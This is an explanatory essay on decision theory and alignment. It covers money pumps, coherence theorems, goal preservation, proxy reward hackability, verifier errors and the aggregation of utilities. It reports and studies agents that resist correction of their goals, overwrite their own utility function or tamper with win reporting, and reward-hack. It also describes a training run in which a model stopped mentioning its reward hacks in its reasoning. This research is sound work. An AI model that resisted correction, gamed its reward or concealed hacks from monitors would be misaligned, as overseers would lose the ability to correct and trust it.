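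The diner may not have made a mistake. The diner ranks the final result below the starting point, but each of the three changes that led there seemed to be an improvement. It isn't clear why that one comparison should count for more than the other three.

Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. On a graph with apples along the bottom and dollars up the side, we can draw lines through combinations that the person finds equally good. These lines fall by $1 for each extra apple at the first rate, and by $2 at the second. A coherent person's indifference lines never cross, but these do, so the person can get from any point on the graph to any other by switching between them, without making a trade they object to. For example, four apples are as good as $4 at the first rate, and $4 is as good as two apples at the second, so four apples are as good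 as two.

The person could also buy a hundredth of an apple for two cents and sell it for one cent. By the same reasoning, they are indifferent to losing a penny and have no settled standard for judging the loss as bad. They can find as good a reason to make their preferences less coherent as to make them more coherent.

This reasoning links separate judgements of indifference into a chain, which works only if indifference is transitive, and this person's preferences are not. The person could insist that each trade is acceptable and that losing the penny is still bad. That doesn't repair the money pump argument, because it leaves two conflicting verdicts and no way to choose between them. Most people find the argument convincing because they are much surer that they want to keep their money than that they prefer mushroom to onion, so they revise the weaker preference. Someone who was surer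 of their preferences about toppings would not have that reason to revise them.

### A pump that works on people who plan ahead

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends each axiom of expected utility with an argument of this kind, but concedes that the usual version fails against anyone with foresight. A diner who knows all three offers in advance can see that accepting onion leads back to mushroom, so they will stop at pineapple. They will have paid a penny for a pizza they prefer to mushroom.

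Gustafsson's solution is to ask for the money first. The diner has the mushroom pizza, and the waiter offers to go away for a penny. If the diner refuses, the waiter will offer onion, and if the diner refuses that too, the waiter will offer pineapple. The diner reasons backwards:

- At the last offer, the diner would take pineapple, which they prefer to mushroom.
- Refusing onion would therefore lead to pineapple. The diner prefers onion, so they would accept it.
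- Refusing to pay would therefore lead to onion. The diner prefers mushroom to onion, even at the cost of a penny, so they pay.

By refusing all three offers, the diner could have kept the mushroom pizza for nothing.

Gustafsson argues that it would be irrational for the diner to stick to a plan of refusing every offer, because at the last offer they would be choosing mushroom while preferring pineapple. If the diner instead changes their preferences to fit the plan, the argument has succeeded, since they had to give up their original preferences. Gustafsson also considers a diner who especially dislikes paying for nothing. He thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because once the diner can no longer keep the free pizza, its loss is a sunk cost.

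His main assumption is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. He does not claim that coherent preferences are useful or that anyone is likely to meet such a waiter. The assumption determines which of the diner's verdicts counts. But it comes from a theory of rationality, so a diner who rejects that theory can still consider the loss unimportant.

The assumption also has to be narrow. Someone could make the diner an endless series of offers, each adding to the diner's winnings, but take everything back and charge a fee if the diner never stops accepting. Even a person with faultless preferences must stop at some point and give up money they could have had. So Gustafsson treats paying for nothing as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't treat failing to get as much as possible as one.

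### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety often go further, citing theorems as proof that an agent without a utility function is liable to suffer avoidable losses. They infer that sufficiently advanced machines will maximise expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems they cite and found none with that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to utility functions, but do not concern avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

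Money pumps might fill the gap, but they rely on assumptions that an agent may not satisfy, so they are not theorems about all agents. Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. An agent that starts with the egg and the dollar might trade both for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

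The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. This rule doesn't make it choose against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the same holds in general for agents that know what offers are coming, can reason backwards and have transitive strict preferences.

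Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. It assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options that remain. If so, the lost dollar is a sunk cost by the time the agent has the album, and taking the egg isn't irrational. But a machine could follow Thornley's rule even if rationality doesn't require it, and that is enough to undermine the prediction that advanced machines must have utility functions.

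The money pump argument works only against circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with such preferences will sometimes pay for something it could have kept, if it would pay something for each improvement and judges every choice by what it can still get. An agent that can't rank some options against each other can avoid this loss. No money pump gives an agent with coherent preferences a reason to change them.

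### Why goals tend to protect themselves

A coherent agent can still consider what would happen if it had another utility function. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

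*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. This applies only to final goals, so a chess machine that learns of a better opening should still abandon the old one.

Suppose a machine has 100 games left to play and its utility function gives it a point for every chess win. It can keep this function, under which it will win 60 games. It can adopt a function that also gives a point for every win at checkers, in which case it will divide its time and win 30 games of chess and 40 of checkers. Or it can adopt a function that gives a point for every game, whatever the result. It would then stop trying and win only 5 games of chess. There are at least three ways to score these options:

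| New function | Score by the present function | Score by the new function | Score by the present function, if the machine expects to play as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess wins (no change) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Chess and checkers wins | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| A point for every game | 5 | 100 | 60 |

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses agents that use each kind of score. A realistic agent foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the results by its present function, so it keeps playing chess. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the function it will have by then, so it chooses a point for every game. An ignorant agent doesn't foresee any effect on its behaviour, so all three options look equally good to it, and it may damage itself by accident.

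Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the course of events up to each step, and let u₁ be the agent's first utility function, u₂ its second, and so on. The realistic agent maximises the expected value of

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

and the hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, neither sum can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The hedonistic agent can always reach this maximum by adopting a function that equals 1 whatever happens. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a machine plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the instruction "return 1".

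A realistic agent whose first policy is optimal provably never turns itself into an agent that does worse by its first utility function. A change that led to worse choices after some possible event would lower the expected sum of utility under that function, so an optimal policy would not include it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

Whether keeping one's goals is better than changing them depends on which utility function is used for scoring. Everitt and colleagues score every agent by its first utility function because they assume it captures what the designers want. They acknowledge that the realistic agent's good performance is then "nearly tautological". If each agent is instead scored by the utility function it ends up with, the hedonistic agent does at least as well as any other.

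The realistic agent's tendency to keep its first utility function is also a problem if the designers made a mistake in that function, because the agent will resist correction. The theorem does not cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone but tampers with the program that reports whether it has won.

Agents sometimes have reason to accept a new goal. If the chess machine's owners will switch it off unless it takes up checkers, it will win no more chess games if it refuses and 30 more if it accepts. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and defeated military systems that give up some of their goals to avoid destruction. Bostrom adds that an agent may discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. In each case, the agent uses its old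 utility function to decide whether to adopt the new one.

### Must an agent care about goals it won't have?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes it easier to achieve. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the necessary means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one.

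In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic imagines that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she makes a mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and gives up a necessary means to it. In the critic's view, this is true even though she spends that day painting and no longer has the goal on the second, so she never seems to neglect a goal she has.

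Whether Marian should press the button depends on what she wants on the first day. If she wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she wants tomorrow, she should press it. If an unpainted wall counts as a failure only while she wants it painted, she avoids failure whether or not she presses it. Her skill at finding ways to achieve her goals doesn't determine which of these desires she has.

Another participant thought developers would probably build machines with the first kind of desire, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it requires stronger assumptions than the original argument, which was meant to apply to any superintelligence, however alien.

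### Preferences about preferences

People sometimes disapprove of their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The second desire is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences, and it seems to let agents criticise their utility functions from within. Bostrom includes such preferences among the reasons an agent might deliberately change its final goals. For example, an agent might have the final goal of becoming the type of agent that acts out of compassion.

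Suppose the chess machine still values each chess win at 1, but also assigns a value of 40 to caring about something besides chess. Keeping its goals still scores 60, while taking up checkers now scores 30 + 40 = 70, so the machine accepts the change. The 40 points were already part of its utility function before the change. Gustafsson observes that an agent's overall preferences should already include any second-order preferences, since outcomes describe everything the agent cares about.

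The further ranking here is a ranking of motives, along with a rate at which the machine will trade better motives for chess wins. At a value of 20 instead of 40, the machine would have kept its goals. Using this ranking to judge the desire to win at chess is not circular, and writing it down makes the standard explicit. The circularity returns when someone asks whether the ranking of motives is itself good. Similarly, one can ask why the smoker's wish to quit should have authority over the craving, and not the reverse. A third-order preference might settle that, but one could ask the same question about it.

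### What we would want if we knew more

Perhaps the right test of a utility function is whether the agent would still want it after learning and thinking more. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, presents Yudkowsky's version of this idea. In its example, someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice, but the fridge contains only lemonade. The friend brings the lemonade, assuming the person would have wanted it if they had known what was in the fridge.

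Extrapolated volition is what a person's present way of making decisions would lead to if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. For example, someone who campaigns to ban green shoes may think they are doing it out of kindness, then change their mind when they discover how bitter they feel towards people who wear them. On this theory, what is right for a person is whatever they would conclude at the end of this process, so people can be wrong about what is right for them.

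The process starts from the person's actual mind. A pill that made people want to commit murder would therefore not make murder right, just as a pill that changes how many apples you think are on a table doesn't change the number of apples. This rules out the hedonistic agent's trick of adopting an easier standard. Unlike the realistic agent's method, the process also allows a person's present goals to be mistaken.

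But the process must distinguish arguments that improve someone's judgement from experiences that merely change it, such as looking at a spiral of pixels that in effect hacks the brain. Arbital draws this distinction using whatever conditions people would themselves endorse, so the same minds being tested also rank the arguments. It also considers the rule that we should adopt whichever method of deciding what is right would lead to the most paperclips. People can reject this rule because it is plainly not what they mean by "right", but a machine whose only goal is paperclips would not object to it.

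The method is circular, but it can still change people's minds. Someone who wants revenge may give it up after hearing what revenge does to societies, and may be unable to predict this change. But the method cannot show that a human starting point is better than the machine's without relying on human standards. It may not even give each person a single answer, because hearing the same arguments in a different order could lead them to different values. Someone would then have to decide which order is best.

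The researcher Paul Christiano proposes a similar definition in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. For a possible world w,

U(w) = my verdict on how good w is, after an idealised process of reflection

Calling a process of reflection idealised ranks it above other processes, but the definition doesn't include that ranking. Christiano suggests that the same test may be easier to apply to actions than to whole worlds, which are so complex that we might have to become very different people to evaluate them. The process would then only need to be as wise as the AI system it guides, but we would still have to choose a process.

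### Standards from outside

We can avoid the circle by choosing a standard, W, that doesn't depend on the agent, such as its designers' wishes or the total happiness of everyone affected. We can then compare utility functions by how closely their rankings of prospects match W's, or by how good the results would be, judged by W, if an agent had each function. These two methods can give different answers.

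Bostrom notes that an agent may miss good deals if others don't trust it, so it may benefit from making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others verify this. Suppose an agent whose utility function is exactly W can achieve only 50 units of what W measures, because nobody will deal with it. An agent that also values keeping its word for its own sake might achieve 80, which would make its utility function better by the standard of W, even though it matches W less closely.

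Neither comparison is circular, as long as W doesn't come from the function we are judging. But each shows only that one function is better than another according to W. Realists about betterness and their critics disagree about whether W is the correct standard. People who accept W can still use it to criticise an agent that doesn't. If the chess machine changes its utility function to give itself a point for every game, its designer can call the new function worse, even though the machine has a perfect score by that function.

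## What goes wrong when an agent is trained on one function and judged by another?

The designer who objects to the chess machine's new function judges the machine by a standard that it doesn't maximise. People who train machines often do the same, because few of them can write down exactly what they want. They train an agent on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the intended one, and then judge its behaviour by the intended one. Researchers call the resulting failures reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course, and universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

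### Three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of available policies in strictly opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's values under the two functions, this means that there are available policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy and the intended function are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. An agent that improves by the proxy then never gets worse by the intended function. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score even if the intended function scores one higher.

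Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, so the true rewards are (1, 1, 1). The proxy (1, 1, 0) leaves out the kitchen, and the proxy (1, 0, 0) leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | True value | Score by (1, 1, 0) | Score by (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
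| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy (1, 1, 0) never reverses the true order. An outcome that scores higher has at least one more clean room out of the attic and bedroom, and a dirty kitchen can cancel only one room. The proxy (1, 0, 0) can reverse the order, because it scores a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

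A proxy can also fail by ignoring how much the rooms differ in importance. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy (1, 1, 1) is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. But Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule that covers every case, so the designer has to compare every pair of sets of rooms.

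### Why the safe proxy fails

So far the robot has always cleaned a fixed set of rooms. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9, it scores 0.9 by the proxy (1, 1, 0) and 1.9 by the true function. If it cleans only the attic, it scores 1 by both. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so even the safe proxy is hackable once random policies are allowed.

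Cleaning only the attic scores the same under the proxy as cleaning both the attic and the kitchen, but cleaning both is worth 1 more to the owner. If trying to clean both adds even a small chance of skipping the attic, then cleaning only the attic scores higher under the proxy, which is the wrong ranking for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If an agent can choose any action probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that gives every policy the same value is useless for training.

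The proof is short for an agent that can choose at random between whole policies. An unhackable pair of functions has a policy that is best by both and a policy that is worst by both. For the robot, these are cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. If it cleans everything with probability λ and nothing otherwise, this gamble is worth 2λ by the proxy and 3λ by the true function. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 by both, so it matches the gamble at λ = 1/2 by the proxy and at λ = 1/3 by the true function. For any λ in between, the two functions rank the gamble and the attic in opposite orders. With λ = 0.4, the gamble is worth 0.8 by the proxy, which is less than the attic, and 1.2 by the true function, which is more. An unhackable pair allows no such reversal, so every policy must match the same λ under both functions. Both functions then rank policies by λ, and so in the same order. Decision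 theorists used the same method, comparing an option with gambles between the best and the worst, to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

An agent without memory can't always toss one coin and stick to the result. In a hallway, choosing once between "always left" and "always right" is different from choosing at every step. The proof for such agents uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts.

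In the environment with two states and two actions, each policy is a point in a plane, and policies that tie under a reward function lie on a straight line. A policy that gives every action some chance lies on two such lines, one for the proxy and one for the intended function. If the lines cross, they divide the area around it into four wedges. Policies in one wedge are better than the original by both functions, and policies in the opposite wedge are worse by both. Policies in the other two are better by one function and worse by the other. Every point close enough to the original is a policy, so these last two wedges contain policies and the functions are hackable.

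If the lines coincide, the two functions either rank the same side as better or give opposite rankings throughout. Because value is linear, each function's lines are all parallel, so two functions that rank policies the same way around one policy rank them the same way everywhere. With more states and actions, the lines become flat surfaces in more dimensions, but the argument is the same.

The proof still applies if training produces only policies that come close to the best possible score by the proxy. It needs only a small region in which the agent can adjust its action probabilities in every direction, and these policies include such a region, however close the designer requires them to be. For example, cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores 2 by the proxy, which is the maximum, and 2 in truth. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen for certain, and the attic with probability 0.9, scores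 1.9 by the proxy and 2.9 in truth.

Considering only nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action at least 99% of the time in each state, doesn't help either. A robot that cleans both the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.99, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.99 by the proxy and 1.98 by the true function. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 by both, so it ranks higher by the proxy but lower by the true function.

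A designer may want to reward a robot only for washing dishes, without listing everything else that people care about. If that reward is a proxy for all those broader values, the two functions are bound to be hackable. Skalse and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward functions must either include broad human values, which may be too hard, or risk leading to behaviour that goes against them. They caution against drawing strong conclusions, because their definition treats a trivial reversal in the same way as a disastrous one.

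### Choosing from a finite list

This proof doesn't apply if the agent chooses from only finitely many policies, like the robot that always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem for this case. For any intended function and almost any finite set of policies, there is a proxy that ranks the policies somewhat differently from the intended function, doesn't give them all the same value, and never reverses the order of any two policies.

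One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the intended rewards R to −R. Every strict comparison must reverse along the way, and each becomes a tie before it reverses. When the first tie appears, nothing has reversed yet, so one can stop there. In the environment with two states, suppose the owner ranks the four policies, from worst to best, "go to 0", "stay", "go to 1" and "switch". The rewards R(0,0) = 0, R(0,1) = 3, R(1,0) = 2 and R(1,1) = 1 give them the values 1, 1, 3 and 5. This proxy ties "go to 0" with "stay" but gets every other comparison right.

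The original theorem required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, every comparison becomes a tie at the same moment, and the resulting proxy ranks nothing. The simplest example is a set of two policies. A reward function can favour one, favour the other or tie them, so any two reward functions that don't tie them either fully agree or rank them in reverse. The same is true of three policies if one chooses between the other two by coin toss. Designers can easily meet the extra condition, and the correction doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

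The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer may not find it. The method starts from the intended rewards, and anyone who could write those down would not need a proxy. A proxy someone makes up may well be hackable even on a short list of policies, as the proxy (1, 0, 0) was on the robot's eight policies.

A proxy can also be unhackable on some infinite sets of policies. Suppose the robot may clean the kitchen with any probability, but must clean each of the other rooms with probability 0 or 1. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is then unhackable again, because the robot can no longer accept a slightly lower proxy score in exchange for a clean kitchen.

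### The right goal and the wrong map

An agent with the right reward function can still rank policies wrongly if it is mistaken about where its actions lead. A navigation program with an old map may rank a route over a closed bridge first, even though it has the right goal of finding the shortest journey. Many systems plan with a learned model of their environment, called a world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two such models as exploitable if, for the same reward function, some policy is strictly better than another under one model and strictly worse under the other.

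The result for reward functions doesn't automatically carry over to models, because value is not linear in a model's probabilities. Doubling all rewards doubles all values, but changing the probability of one step also changes how often the agent reaches everything after it. The paper's proof therefore uses slopes, comparing how small adjustments to a policy's action probabilities change its value under each model. If some adjustment raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies just before and just after it form a reversal. If no policy has such an adjustment, the two models rank all policies alike. So when an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, an imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks policies correctly or gives every policy the same value. This also holds for policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. The same proof works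 for reward functions, so it is another way to prove the result of Skalse and colleagues.

For finite sets of policies, there is no matching guarantee that a safe but different model exists. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that earns 1 and another that earns nothing. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one state. This case is less worrying than the missing guarantee suggests, because any world model, however wrong, ranks the three policies correctly, so no safe model could rank them differently. Nobody yet knows a general condition that separates safe finite sets from unsafe ones.

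Ignoring small reversals gives a more practical result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states after any action. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. If it is no longer than

H = ½(1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

then no policy can beat another by more than ε according to the model and lose to it by more than ε in reality. When ε is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability is then safe for a horizon of 11 steps, and one that misplaces at most 0.01% is safe for 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

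If a proxy's reward is always within d of the true reward at each step, the value it gives a policy is within d/(1 − γ) of the true value. So one policy can't beat another by more than d/(1 − γ) under the proxy and also lose by more than d/(1 − γ) under the true reward. A hackable proxy may therefore be good enough if its errors are small everywhere, but the proxies in famous failures had large errors in a few places.

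### From possible reversals to real ones

Hackability means that a reversal exists somewhere among the available policies, not that training will find it. The definition also treats the two functions alike, though only one guides training. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly on its proxy and very well on human values. The two functions are therefore hackable, but Skalse and colleagues note that a robot is unlikely to discover such behaviour while learning to wash dishes.

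Simple behaviour that is actually good but scores only moderately on the proxy is more of a concern. An agent may learn this behaviour early, which leads people to trust the proxy, and then abandon it for something that scores higher. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the proxy score and true performance rose together at first, but then true performance suddenly collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues built proxies for nine settings and trained agents on them, and reward hacking occurred in five of the nine.

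*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when training does reach a reversal. It studies a common way of training language models on mathematics and programming, in which a program called a verifier checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. The answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Code can pass the tests and still be wrong for inputs the tests leave out.

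Let p be the proportion of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the proportion of correct answers is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but q may rise as well. If p goes from 0.6 to 0.8 while q goes from 0.3 to 0.6, correct answers fall from 42% to 32%. In general, correctness falls whenever

p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

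Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two causes. First, accepted errors influence training in proportion to how common they already are, so a large share tends to grow. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors more likely still, for example if accepted errors have even more of the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones. The second effect can also work in the opposite direction and limit accepted errors.

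In Moya and colleagues' simulations of simple choice tasks, the effect of training depended on what share of the answers accepted by the verifier were wrong at the start. At 10%, training improved both the verifier's score and true correctness. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The reward in all three runs failed to distinguish correct answers from accepted errors, but this did no harm in the 10% run during the recorded period.

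### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from the training record which of these cases they are in, even if the record includes every question, answer, score and change to the model. The verifier's scores are the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct, so the record is the same too. An alarm based only on the record would therefore go off as often when there were no errors as when there were.

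For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Suppose half of the accepted answers are of one type and half of another. An adjustment that discourages the first type helps if that type is wrong, but if the second type is wrong instead, it discourages correct answers. These proofs consider every pattern of errors that fits the verifier's scores. A developer who knows something about the task, or reads some of the answers, has information that the proofs exclude.

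Moya and colleagues use such information in a method that relies on audits, in which someone determines whether an accepted answer is correct. The method adjusts training to make the errors found by audits less likely, but only in ways that keep the overall acceptance rate rising as fast as before, at least at that moment. Any probability that accepted errors lose then goes to correct answers.

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing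 a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

The researchers designed this test to produce reward hacking. They had first trained the model on a mixture that included 30% accepted errors, and copying the hint was an easy way to pass. So the 2.2% is weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. The success of partial audits is more informative, since the theory guarantees success only if the audits cover all the model's errors. That success may depend on the errors all being of the same kind, because discouraging the audited ones then discourages the rest.

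### A penalty on the wrong thing

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning might supply the missing information, but training can spoil it as a source, as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

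According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Anyone who looked only at the model's vocabulary would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

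In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, although the evidence comes from very few runs. The penalty scored unmentioned hacks above mentioned ones, but a developer who wants to catch hacks would rank them the other way round.

### Restricting, limiting and correcting

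A designer who can't write down the intended function can still restrict the agent's policies. If the robot's owner requires it to clean the kitchen every time, the proxy (1, 1, 0) ranks all the remaining policies correctly, even if the robot acts at random in the other rooms. This works because the rule covers exactly what the proxy leaves out, so the designer has to know what that is.

Testing is another kind of restriction. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned reward functions to produce policies in a safe setting, and checking those policies before anyone relies on them. People then use the proxy only to generate candidates, and choose among a finite number of them by their own standards.

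A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimises. In 2016, the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions that a trusted policy might take. If it picks from the top tenth, no action can be more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy. So if the trusted policy has a 0.1% chance of taking a disastrous action, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1%, however wrong the proxy is. The drawback is that the quantilizer will also seldom take much better actions if the trusted policy would almost never take them.

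Stopping training early is a simpler limit. In the simulation that began with 30% of accepted answers wrong, training should have stopped when correctness peaked. But the verifier's score kept rising after that, so finding the peak would have required checking some answers independently of the verifier.

The remaining option is to correct the proxy where its errors affect what the agent does. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction g to it:

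corrected reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

The method trains a policy on the current reward function and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. People judge which of two courses of events is better, and the method adjusts g to fit their judgements, then repeats the process with a newly trained policy. Since most reward hacking comes from scoring some behaviour too highly, the method is designed to favour lowering the score of the worse course of events over raising the score of the better one. It is also designed to leave the scores alone where the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly.

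Under strong assumptions, including judgements without mistakes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy by the intended function. The corrected proxy and the intended function are then unhackable relative to those two policies, but the result doesn't establish how the corrected proxy ranks any others. The comparison includes the policy the agent will actually follow, which makes it more useful than a correct ranking of policies the agent will never consider.

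They tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, the original proxy rewarded a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and the cars learned to block a slip road to keep other vehicles off the motorway. In another, a program that gave insulin to a patient with diabetes kept costs down in a way that harmed the patient's health. In every task, the repaired proxy led to better results than the reference policy, and the method did at least as well as every alternative given the same number of judgements. The judgements came from a simulation based on the true reward function, with some random mistakes, so real people may be harder to learn from.

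Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired functions, for longer than they had trained policies during the repairs. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic task and in a task about pandemic lockdowns. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse. A proxy that has passed every comparison so far may therefore need new comparisons when the agent optimises it harder.

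## How can options be compared when several utility functions count?

The designers in these examples each judged a machine by one intended function. Many choices involve several functions, because they affect several people or because the person choosing is unsure which values are right. If one option is best under every function, the choice is easy. Otherwise, one approach is to add up the utilities, but the total depends on how each function is scaled.

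### An exchange rate between people

Suppose Ann and Ben rank two options in opposite orders:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sum if Ben's utilities are doubled | 1 | 1.2 |

The first sum favours A and the second favours B. But doubling Ben's numbers is a positive affine transformation, so it changes none of his preferences, even among gambles, and none of his choices could show which scale is correct. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord similarly write in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

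People still make such comparisons every day, as when a parent decides which of two children needs help more. In a passage that Broome quotes, Harsanyi wanted to compare what he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat. He proposed asking what a sailboat would do for him if he had the friend's hobby and skill. This turns a comparison between two people into one person's comparison of two imagined lives, which someone else might weigh differently.

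### Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1950s Harsanyi offered a justification for adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem for a fixed group of people, with three assumptions:

- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person also satisfies them.
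- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents the overall ranking:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where every weight is positive. In outline, two prospects that give everyone the same expected utility must be equally good overall, so overall utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two prospects averages everyone's expected utility, and it averages the overall utility in the same proportions. Only a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, behaves this way.

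The theorem does not determine the weights. A ranks above B if Ann and Ben both have a weight of 1, but below B if Ben's weight rises to 2, and both rankings satisfy all three assumptions. Harsanyi had a second argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. But the observer must already know whether being Ann under A is better than being Ben under B. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but thought they would pick whatever was best for the worst-off.

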